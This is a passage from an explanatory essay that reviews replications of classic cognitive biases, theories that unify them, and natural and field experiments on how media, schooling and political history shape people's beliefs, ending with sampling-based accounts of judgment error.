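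Gilad Feldman, a psychologist then at the University of Hong Kong, has led the largest set of retests in this area, many of them carried out by his students. *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making* (Feldman, 2019) reports 23 successes, 3 partial successes, 6 unclear results and 7 likely failures. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 retests that the team began in 2019 and 2020, some of them in social psychology. Sixteen (57%) succeeded. Researchers who bet on the results beforehand had predicted 70%.

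Klein and colleagues found that results depended on which effect they were testing, and hardly at all on whether a sample came from the United States or abroad, or whether people took part in a laboratory or online. This gives little support to defenders of failed effects, who often say that the new participants were the wrong kind of people. However, most of the samples came from rich Western countries.

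Effects of subtle cues have done worst when retested. Hartmann, Azevedo and colleagues list hundreds of retested effects in *Replications & Reversals*, but warn that volunteers compiled the entries and that nobody has checked them all. One entry covers a 1998 report that people who had just thought about professors did 13% better on a trivia quiz than people who had thought about football hooligans. In a 2018 retest with 4,493 people, the difference was 0.02%.

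The table below covers 14 well-known biases. A successful retest shows that people still behave as they did in the original experiment, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour is a mistake.

| Bias | What people do | Result of retests |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimating** | | |
| Anchoring | Give estimates too close to a number they have just considered | Held in every sample, with large effects |
| Base-rate neglect | Give too little weight to how common something is | Held on average |
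| Conjunction fallacy | Judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone | Held in one case, failed in another |
| **Choosing** | | |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses | Held at about half the original size |
| Sunk cost | Persist with something because of money or effort they cannot get back | Held, but small |
| Omission bias | Judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing | Held |
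| Status quo bias | Prefer an option because it is the existing one | Held in three choices out of four |
| **Judging oneself** | | |
| Overconfidence | Overrate their performance, their rank or the accuracy of their knowledge | Depends on which of the three |
| Better-than-average effect | Rate themselves above the average person | Held |
| Hindsight bias | Overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened | Held |
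| Bias blind spot | Think they are less biased than other people | Held |
| **Judging others** | | |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain behaviour by character and give too little weight to the situation | Held, with a large effect |
| Ingroup bias | Favour members of their own group | Held on average, fairly small |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it turned out | Held |

### Estimating

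Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with a wheel of fortune. They spun it in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65.

Klein and colleagues used four questions from a later study, about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before answering, each person saw a number that was much too low or much too high. The gap between the two groups' answers ranged from 1.17 standard deviations for the distance to 2.42 for the babies, and it was statistically significant in all 36 samples for all four questions. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.17 means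 that a random person who saw the high number will give a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% if the numbers had no effect.

The effect seems larger in the retest than in the original study, which found an average gap of 0.93, but the designs differed. The original had people answer more than once and averaged over 15 questions. The retest also gave people true information about the distance from San Francisco to New York. Some read that it is more than 1,500 miles, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles. Someone who has no idea of the distance should guess lower after reading the first. The wheel of fortune is better evidence of a mistake, because its number has nothing to do with Africa.

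Many Labs 2 retested the stronger claim that a number can influence people who see it in passing. Participants forecast the sales of a new phone called either the P17 or the P97, and the name made no reliable difference to their forecasts. Anchoring therefore seems to require people to consider the number as a possible answer.

In a study of base-rate neglect, Kahneman and Tversky told people that a psychologist had written descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some heard that 70 of the 100 were engineers, others that 30 were. One description, of a man called Dick, fit both professions equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the chance that he was an engineer should have stayed at 70% or 30%, depending on the group. The median answer in both groups was 50%. In his review of experiments like Edwards's, Benjamin also found that people on average give prior odds too little weight. Their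 answers improve when they can count cases, as in the medical test example.

In one version of the Linda problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, 85% of 142 students committed the conjunction fallacy. In 2021 Feldman's team tested 1,032 people in a repeat of a joint study by researchers on both sides of the dispute over this fallacy. The team asked how many people fitted each description, a kind of wording that Gigerenzer says removes most of the error. They found the fallacy for Linda but not for a second character, James. So this wording does not always remove the error, which also depends on the character described.

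### Choosing

The best-known framing experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Under the first programme, 200 people will be saved. Under the second, there is a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% of people chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme. The two versions describe the same outcomes, so a person's choice should not depend on which one they read.

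Klein and colleagues found the same pattern, but their estimate was 0.60 standard deviations, down from 1.13. By a rough calculation from their test statistic, the share choosing the safe programme differed by a little under 30 percentage points between the versions, assuming the two programmes were about equally popular overall. The original difference was 50 points. The retest had 6,271 people, and results varied no more from place to place than chance would produce, so the smaller figure is a much better guide.

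People who switch may not be inconsistent, however. In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" would then mean at least 400. The first version would then make the safe programme look better because it leaves open the possibility of saving more people. In Mandel's experiments the framing effect vanished when the wording was changed to "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported that the effect survived such clarifications, so it remains disputed how much of it comes from ambiguous wording.

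In their 1985 paper on sunk costs, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine that they had bought tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. The money was gone either way, but 54% chose the expensive trip. Klein and colleagues tested a similar idea with a football match on a freezing day. People said they were more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, by 0.27 of a standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, someone asked about a paid ticket would give a higher answer than someone asked about a free one about 58% of the time.

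That is close to the 0.23 found in the original football study, which had too few people to rule out chance. Half of the 36 samples did not show a significant difference on their own. This is common for a small effect, because a sample of 100 people would miss a difference of this size more often than not. Someone who read only a few of these studies could easily conclude that the sunk cost effect does not exist.

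In a 1991 experiment on omission bias, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron described a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. People judge the recommendation more harshly, although he wants the same result in both cases. Feldman's team repeated the experiment with 313 people and found a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

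The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced status quo bias in 1988. In one of their questions, some people inherited cash to invest, while others inherited money already in a particular investment. An investment was more popular among people who already had it. Feldman's team retested four of the questions and found the bias in three, but not in the one about the colour of a car.

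### Judging oneself

In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence. People can overestimate their own performance, such as by expecting 8 right answers out of 10 and getting 6. They can overrate their position relative to others. Or they can be too sure that they know something. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks they do the reverse, so neither of the first two kinds is a general human tendency.

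The third kind is more consistent. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to give ranges they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. Only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside those ranges, but about 43% did.

The best-known figure for the better-than-average effect comes from a 1981 survey by Ola Svenson, in which 93% of American participants placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers. Driving is familiar and most people find it easy, and Moore and Healy would expect people to overrate their position on such tasks. Feldman's team retested another classic study, on personality traits, with 1,573 people and again found that people attribute desirable traits to themselves more than to others.

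In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Others were told that the British had won, and when asked how likely this had seemed from the rest of the description, they answered about 57%. This hindsight bias held up in a retest with 890 people, where Feldman's team found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The bias makes it hard to learn from mistakes, since people who think they "knew it all along" see no reason to change how they think.

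In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see themselves as less prone to bias than others. Feldman's team repeated their work in three experiments with a total of 969 people and found the same tendency, with a gap of about one standard deviation. The gap was smaller for ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination. People usually can't notice their own biases the way they can notice themselves procrastinating.

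### Judging others

Edward Jones and Victor Harris ran the classic experiment on the fundamental attribution error in 1967. Students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and guessed what its writer really thought, on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). When the writers had chosen their own side, guesses averaged about 60 for the pro-Castro writer and 17 for the anti-Castro one. Other students knew that the writers had been told which side to take, and their guesses averaged about 44 and 23.

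An assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's views, but these students still rated the writers of pro-Castro and anti-Castro essays 21 points apart, half the 42-point gap when writers chose their side. Some gap may be reasonable, since a person who argues well for Castro might have some sympathy for him, but it is hard to see why an assigned essay should count for half as much as a freely chosen one.

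Many Labs 2 had people read essays about the death penalty whose writers had been assigned a side. Readers still thought the writers held the views they argued for. The views they attributed to the writers differed by about 1.8 standard deviations between those who read an essay in favour and those who read one against, one of the largest effects in any of the retests.

Textbooks long taught the related idea that people explain others' behaviour by character but their own by circumstances. This has held up poorly. When Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies in 2006, the average difference was close to zero. People do read too much into what others do under pressure, but there is little sign that they generally explain their own behaviour differently.

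In a 1971 study of ingroup bias, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told teenage boys in Bristol that they were being grouped by trivial criteria, such as whether they had overestimated the number of dots on a screen, but assigned them at random. The boys then divided money between other boys they could not identify, and most gave more to members of their own group. In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled 212 results on cooperation and found that people cooperated more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation.

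In a 1988 study of outcome bias, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge a surgeon's decision to carry out a risky operation. The students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the surgeon had known the same things in both cases. Outcomes are informative when an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, but these students had all the relevant facts. When Feldman's team repeated the study with 692 people, the gap between the ratings was about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

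### Seventeen biases from six beliefs

Long lists of biases say little about why people make these errors, and two groups of researchers have tried to explain many of them at once. Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, propose that many biases are forms of confirmation bias. In their account, people hold a few basic beliefs and handle information in ways that fit them. The researchers trace 17 biases to six such beliefs:

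| Basic belief | An example of a bias it might produce |
|---|---|
| My experience is a reasonable reference | Overestimating how much other people notice one's appearance |
| I make correct assessments | Bias blind spot |
| I am good | Better-than-average effect |
| My group is a reasonable reference | Seeing one's own nation as more typically European than others |
| My group is good | Ingroup bias |
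| People's attributes, not their circumstances, shape outcomes | Fundamental attribution error and outcome bias |

The second belief, that one generally sees things correctly, is natural because people are right about most everyday things, such as where they left their keys or what happens when they drop a cup, and often never find out when they are wrong. They have no such direct experience of other people's judgments, so when someone disagrees with them, they conclude that the other person is biased. The same belief could explain why supporters of opposing sides in a conflict often each think that the same news report favours the other side.

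Oeberst and Imhoff argue that none of this requires a wish to feel superior, though they accept that such a wish can make a bias stronger. Someone who thinks their own group is good, and has no particular opinion of other groups, will favour their own without thinking the others are bad.

The theory offers explanations for the blind spot, the better-than-average effect and the three biases about other people, and could be extended to hindsight bias. It does not address framing, sunk costs or the conjunction fallacy. It may also rename the biases rather than explain them, because the belief "I am good" is close to a description of the better-than-average effect.

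Oeberst and Imhoff make predictions that could show whether the theory does more than this. People who strongly show one bias should also tend to show others that stem from the same belief. People should favour a group they do not belong to as much as their own if they believe it is good. Looking for reasons why the basic belief might be false should weaken all 17 biases. This method, known as "considering the opposite", has already reduced anchoring and hindsight bias in experiments, but that is weak support for the theory because anchoring is not one of the 17.

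### A drive for coherence

Simon and Read (2023) suggest in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* that when people combine many pieces of information into one conclusion, the mind adjusts the pieces until they fit together. In an old experiment they describe, people read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and then discovers that Jim wrote some poems Bob loves. Asked how Bob would react, 46% said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think less of the poems.

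Simon and Read represent this as a network. Each idea has a value, positive if the person accepts or likes it and negative if not, and each link between two ideas has a weight, positive if they go together and negative if they conflict. The coherence of the network is:

coherence = ½ × the sum, over every i and j, of (value of i × weight of the link × value of j)

The half is there because the sum counts each pair twice. Suppose that for Bob, Jim has a value of −1, the poems have +1, and the link between a writer and his work has a weight of +1. The coherence is −1. It rises to +1 if Bob changes either Jim's value to +1 or the poems' value to −1. Strongly held values are harder to change, so the weaker one usually changes.

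In a study by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, people judged a libel case that depended on six separate points, such as whether a statement was true and whether the writer had a good motive. When people first rated these points on their own, their answers were mostly unrelated. After deciding the case, they tended to see all six points as favouring the party they had sided with. For example, the correlation between the verdict and one point, about which analogy fitted the case, rose from −0.03 to 0.68. The evidence had not changed, so the verdict must have influenced how people saw it, when the influence should only run the other way. Most people were also very confident in their verdict, although the case was finely balanced.

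Simon and Read use the same process to explain confirmation bias, hindsight bias, outcome bias, ingroup bias and motivated reasoning. The network can include wishes and feelings as well as beliefs. In one of their experiments, people decided whether a student had cheated in an exam. Those who knew that a drunk driver had killed the student's brother were less likely to find her guilty and saw the evidence against her as weaker.

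This is the main difference between the two theories. Simon and Read object that Oeberst and Imhoff leave out motives and emotions, even though three of the six basic beliefs, including "I am good", are things people plainly want to believe. They also say that Oeberst and Imhoff use confirmation bias to explain other biases without explaining confirmation bias itself. Simon and Read's own theory explains little about where the pieces of information come from. This is a gap because a person who has met only one side of a question can form a coherent picture of it without distorting anything.

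### Joining the two theories

Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff (2025), in *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning*, argue that the first theory describes a special case of the second. In the coherence theory, a belief can change how a person sees new information, and the information can change the belief. Oeberst and Imhoff had earlier concentrated on how beliefs affect the way people see information. The 2025 paper gives two answers to the question of when the influence will run mostly in that direction.

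The first is when the belief is strong. People with stronger beliefs should distort new information more and change their minds less. This is hard to test because a strong belief can move less in percentage points even if a person follows Bayes' rule. If two people see evidence that is four times as probable if their belief is false as if it is true, someone who was 50% sure would fall to 20%, a drop of 30 points, while someone who was 95% sure would fall to about 83%, a drop of 12. Researchers would need to compare changes in odds to detect any bias.

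It is also unclear what counts as a strong belief. Oeberst and colleagues point out that a belief can be extreme, confident or personally important, and that these do not always have the same effect. In Hart and colleagues' review of selective exposure, for instance, conviction and confidence had opposite effects. The 2025 paper also illustrates strong belief with the flood prophecy Festinger studied, which is poor evidence now that Kelly's archival work has contradicted the original account.

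The second answer concerns beliefs people have only just picked up, like the suggestion that a stranger is an extravert in Snyder and Swann's interviews. Oeberst and colleagues expect such a belief to bias people only if it doesn't conflict with something they already believe and they don't meet clear evidence against it. They knew of no study that had tested this directly, and one experiment seems to count against their prediction. In 2012 Lars Hall and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a questionnaire on political and moral issues, then asked them to explain their views. Many people defended the opposite of what they had originally said. Oeberst and colleagues suggest that these people may have been trying not to look careless, or may not have cared enough to object.

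Most studies measure either how people treat new information or how much their beliefs change afterwards. Researchers would have to measure both in the same people to find out which influences the other.

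## How much does exposure shape what people believe?

Both theories begin with information that has already reached a person. It is hard to tell how much that information shapes someone's beliefs, because people partly choose what they are exposed to. A regular viewer of the conservative American channel Fox News may hold her views because of what it broadcasts, or may watch it because she already held them. To find out which, researchers look for cases in which something other than a person's own views changed their exposure, such as their year of birth, a border, a school reform or random assignment in an experiment.

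### Living through a crash

Nobody chooses which stock market they grow up with. The economists Malmendier and Nagel (2009), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether Americans who had lived through poor returns took fewer financial risks later. They combined a long-running survey of household finances with the history of the markets, and gave each household an "experienced return", which is a weighted average of the returns during its head's lifetime. The weight of the return k years ago is:

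weight = (age − k)^λ ÷ the sum of the same expression over every past year of life

If λ is zero, all years count equally, and if it is above zero, recent years count more. At λ = 1.5, which is close to the best-fitting value, last year's return gets about 8% of the weight in a 30-year-old's average and 4% in a 60-year-old's. A crash that leaves last year's return 50 percentage points below normal therefore lowers the younger person's average by about four points and the older person's by about two.

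In survey data from 1960 to 2007, *Depression Babies* found that people who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own stocks, and more pessimistic about future returns. Those who did own stocks put a smaller share of their money into them. Low bond returns made people less likely to own bonds, so people seem to have learned about a particular investment and not just become more timid. The effect faded slowly, and returns early in life still mattered decades later. Malmendier and Nagel think this effect explains why few young households owned stocks in the early 1980s, after a decade of poor returns, and why many did in the late 1990s, after a decade of good ones.

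Anyone can look up how stocks did in the 1930s, so if people gave equal weight to returns they had read about and returns they had lived through, their birth years would make no difference. But Malmendier and Nagel's study was not an experiment. It controlled for age, calendar year and household characteristics, but generations also differ in ways that surveys do not record. The effect is also not universal. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted whether they held stocks if they had grown up in West Germany, but not if they had grown up in the communist East.

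### Two Germanys

East and West Germans lived under different economic systems for 45 years. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) compared what the two groups wanted from government after reunification in 1990. East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more, even after the researchers allowed for the fact that many of them stood to gain from it. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

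East and West Germans' views may take longer to converge. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that East Germans still favored redistribution more than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that the gap was closing more and more slowly. Some of the difference appeared even in people born after reunification, who probably got it from their parents. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln thought the original gap might have come from communist schooling or from people getting used to a state that did a great deal.

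Some of the gap between East and West Germans, however, predates communist rule or comes from who left the East. In 2020 the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that before the war, the regions that became East Germany already had, for example, a larger working class and lower church attendance than the West. About three million people also left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and they were probably less fond of communism than those who stayed.

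### New textbooks

China introduced new high school textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010. Students who entered high school in the year of the change used the new books and took a university entrance exam based on them, while those a year ahead in the same province kept the old books and exam, as VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* explains. The two groups therefore had different politics lessons for a reason unrelated to their opinions. Because provinces changed in different years, researchers could also allow for anything that affected all Chinese students of a given age.

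Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, used government documents to find out what officials hoped China's new high school textbooks would achieve, then surveyed undergraduates at Peking University. Students who had used the new textbooks viewed how China is governed more positively, had different views on democracy and had more doubts about free markets. The textbooks did not change every attitude that officials had hoped to change, and the evidence on behaviour was mixed. The shift lasted at least into university. Peking University is one of the country's most selective, and its students may have learned the material unusually well, so the effect on other people could be smaller.

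### Free access to blocked news

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to tools for getting around internet censorship. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to visit Western news sites. Chen and Yang could see which foreign sites the students visited.

Free access led students to look for politically sensitive news only when it came with encouragement, and they kept reading after the encouragement ended. This caused substantial and lasting changes in their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes. They became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave the country. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, access with encouragement moved the median student from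 the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, that is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Information also spread slightly from these students to others.

Yang told the American Economic Association that censorship depends on demand as well as supply, though people had long thought of it as a matter of supply alone: "We need to tell people where to look."

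### Paying people to watch the other side

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a more liberal network, for a month. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022), they recruited about 800 voters who said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week, 92% of them Republicans. They offered more than 300 of these voters $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them on what they had seen. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week on average.

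The two channels reported different facts during the pandemic and the presidential campaign. Fox played down the pandemic and implied that Joe Biden, the Democratic candidate, wanted to defund the police. According to *Changing the channel* in Yale Alumni Magazine, people who had switched to CNN were six percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the virus better, six points less likely to believe that Biden would end police funding and seven points more likely to support voting by mail. They also thought worse of Donald Trump and noticed more bias in Fox's coverage. They did not change their party or their views on race, climate or policing. Most went back to Fox afterwards, and many of the effects seem to have faded.

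In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment in Türkiye, where President Erdoğan's party, the AKP, controls most of the mainstream media. They mainly assigned government opponents to pro-government news outlets and government supporters to opposition outlets. The experiment lasted seven months and had 4,720 participants, who followed their outlet on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app and could win rewards in monthly quizzes about its stories.

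People shifted towards the side their outlet supported. Opponents of the government who followed pro-government outlets became five percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the AKP, while government supporters who followed opposition outlets became six points less likely to say so. More than a year after the rewards ended, both groups were still reading more of the other side's news, but only the shift towards the government had lasted. Bowles and colleagues found that pro-government outlets covered a wider range of subjects and that readers found them more entertaining. Outlets with little money or reach concentrated on contentious issues, where opinions may be harder to change.

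Exposure to the other side does not always have this effect. Bowles and colleagues mention an American experiment in which a Twitter account showed people messages from the opposing side for a month. Republicans became more polarized and Democrats did not change.

### Rearranging the feed

In a large experiment, showing people less like-minded content on Facebook had no measurable effect on their political views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the study, which academics ran with researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, though Meta could not block the results. From September to December 2020, around the US presidential election, the researchers showed some of the 23,377 consenting users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such content fell from 54% to 36% of what these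 users saw, and they also saw fewer uncivil posts. But on eight measures, including hostility to the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, they ended up much like the other participants. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

What people see on Facebook may still influence them. Politics made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. People whose feeds the researchers changed saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. If 7% of the removed posts were political, the experiment removed only three or four political posts a day, and most of what replaced them came from neutral sources, not from the other side. Nyhan and colleagues also note that the experiment cannot measure the effect of years of earlier use, and that adding like-minded content might change people more than removing it does.

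An experiment on X supports that last suggestion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on one of the site's two feeds, assigned at random. One feed showed posts from accounts they followed, in chronological order, and the other showed posts chosen by an algorithm. In total, 4,965 people finished the study. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

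| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second was. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. At that size, a random person from the group that switched it on will have a more conservative score than a random person from the group that did not about 53% of the time. The shift came almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

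Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithmic feed showed users about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the time-ordered feed did. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, so even their time-ordered feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, which may be why their views did not move back.

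However, only about a quarter of the participants had been using the time-ordered feed, and they had chosen it. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. The difference between switching on and switching off remained when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but it could still reflect something they did not measure. The results also come from one site in one summer, and the site's owners can change the algorithm at any time.

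Neither experiment changed how people felt about the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did, by targeting only hostile posts. A browser extension used a language model to check each post in the feeds of 1,256 X users for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. About 11% of the posts people saw expressed at least four of these. For a week during the 2024 campaign, the extension moved such posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

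People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), than people whose feeds had not changed, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but the margins of error extend almost to zero. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had about as large an effect as removing nine-tenths of them. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by the time of that survey.

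### Why some exposure changes beliefs

The simplest reason exposure fails to change beliefs is that people don't use what they are offered. Chinese students had to learn their textbooks to get into university, while students with free access to foreign news could ignore it. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) measured this directly by asking 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Some people followed news organisations, and others followed accounts about subjects such as cooking or art.

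Those who followed the news got slightly more questions right in a quiz on current affairs. They were also slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, because they believed more true stories, not because they rejected more false ones. Both gains were over 40% larger among people who had followed both accounts and turned on notifications, and neither was detectable among those who had not followed any. Attitudes to political parties did not change.

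Even people who pay attention learn little from news they have already heard. Once a person has taken a report into account, hearing it again from the same source adds no evidence (its likelihood ratio is 1). Fox viewers learned from CNN because it covered facts that Fox had left out. This suggests that people who do not follow the news at all have the most to learn. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) ran 48 studies that used Instagram advertisements to reach such people with verified facts about subjects such as climate change and vaccines, and their beliefs became more accurate.

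Some effects of exposure take time to appear. In Türkiye, the moderating effect on political opinions was clear only after seven months, and by then an early fall in hostility towards the other side had disappeared. Effects are also more likely to last if the exposure continues. The Fox viewers' new beliefs faded after they went back to Fox, while the Beijing students, who continued to read foreign news, kept their new views. But continued exposure is not always enough. Turkish government supporters were still reading opposition news after its effect on their party loyalties had gone.

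### What twins have in common

Some of the variation in political attitudes does not come simply from experience, and comparing twins gives an estimate of how much comes from genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity in identical twins' attitudes must come from genes. This extra similarity reflects only half of the genetic variation, so the genetic part is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins.

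If scores on a test of conservatism correlate at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives the share of variation that genes account for, 44%. Subtracting that from 0.65 leaves 21% for what the twins share besides genes, such as their parents and neighbourhood. The other 35% comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences and measurement error. The political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found very similar figures in 2005, when they analysed the opinions of thousands of American twins on 28 subjects. They attributed 43% of the variation in overall conservatism to genes and 22% to shared surroundings. For party loyalty, they attributed only 14% to genes and 41% to shared surroundings.

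Critics object that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and that identical twins spend more time together. If that makes their politics more similar, researchers using twin studies will mistake the added similarity for a genetic effect. Researchers disagree about the size of this error. They also haven't found specific genes that explain much. In 2014 Peter Hatemi and colleagues pooled more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies and again found a genetic influence on political views, but when they searched the genome they found no reliable variants.

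Genes may also influence beliefs by affecting what people are exposed to. Hatemi and colleagues reported in 2009 that genes had no detectable effect on political attitudes in childhood and adolescence, but did have one in the early twenties among people who had left their parents' home. Inherited temperament may affect which friends, work and reading people choose once they can decide for themselves, and so what they come to believe.

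This is consistent with the German findings. Twins normally grow up in the same country, under the same government and at the same time, so a twin study cannot measure the effect of any of these. Political attitudes could be 40% heritable in both East and West Germany, and the difference in attitudes between the two could still come entirely from their history.

### An illusion that may not depend on buildings

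Some researchers have argued that surroundings influence even what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with reversed arrowheads, which open outwards at its ends, looks longer than an equally long line with ordinary arrowheads. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested people in more than a dozen societies. Adults in Evanston, Illinois judged the lines equal only when the one with ordinary arrowheads was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw the illusion.

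The researchers suggested that people who live among rectangular buildings learn to see such figures as corners. Arrowheads that open outwards look like the far corner of a room, and ordinary ones look like the near edge of a building. When two lines look the same length, the one that seems farther away should be longer, so the brain adjusts for a distance that isn't there. The San had grown up without rooms of this kind. The result became a standard example of how deeply culture can affect the mind.

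Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025). WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They point out that several other species see the illusion, including fish, and that it works with curved lines and even without lines. People can also experience it by touch, even if they have been blind from birth. They also argue that the old field results were inconsistent. Perhaps their strongest evidence comes from children in India who were blind from birth until surgeons removed their cataracts. The children saw the illusion soon after the operation, before they could have learned much about corners.

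This is good evidence that people can see the illusion without experience of buildings, but experience may still affect how strong it is, and other differences between societies may be real. In a 2025 study by Ivan Kroupin, Helen Davis and Joseph Henrich, most people in Britain and the United States saw rectangles first in an ambiguous pattern, while most Himba villagers in Namibia saw circles. The two groups were not randomly assigned to where they live, and they differ in many ways besides their buildings, so the study cannot show that buildings caused the difference.

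## Can sound reasoning go wrong because of what a person happens to have seen?

People who grew up under a different government or watched a different channel may have reasoned well about what they saw. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler thinks many errors that psychologists attribute to faulty reasoning also start with a biased sample of the world.

### Accurate summaries of poor samples

*The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, by Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, divides judgment into two stages. A person first gets evidence from their surroundings and then processes it mentally. The first stage matters because people can't directly see how dangerous a road is or how able a student is. They see a few accident reports or exam answers, and if these are unrepresentative, even a perfect summary of them will mislead.

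A sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose a train is on time on 90% of days, and many travellers each take it five times. About 59% of them (0.9 to the fifth power) will never see a delay and may conclude that the train is always on time. A more cautious traveller could use the rule of succession, which treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand. It adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, so five punctual trains out of five give an estimate of six out of seven, or 86%.

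A sample can also be unrepresentative because of how someone selected it, and a person can correct for that only by knowing how the selection worked. In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), Fiedler argued that people lack the ability to notice and correct such biases. Fiedler and Juslin's 2006 collection, *Information Sampling and Adaptive Cognition*, describes people as naive intuitive statisticians, who use the data they have well but are uncritical about where it came from.

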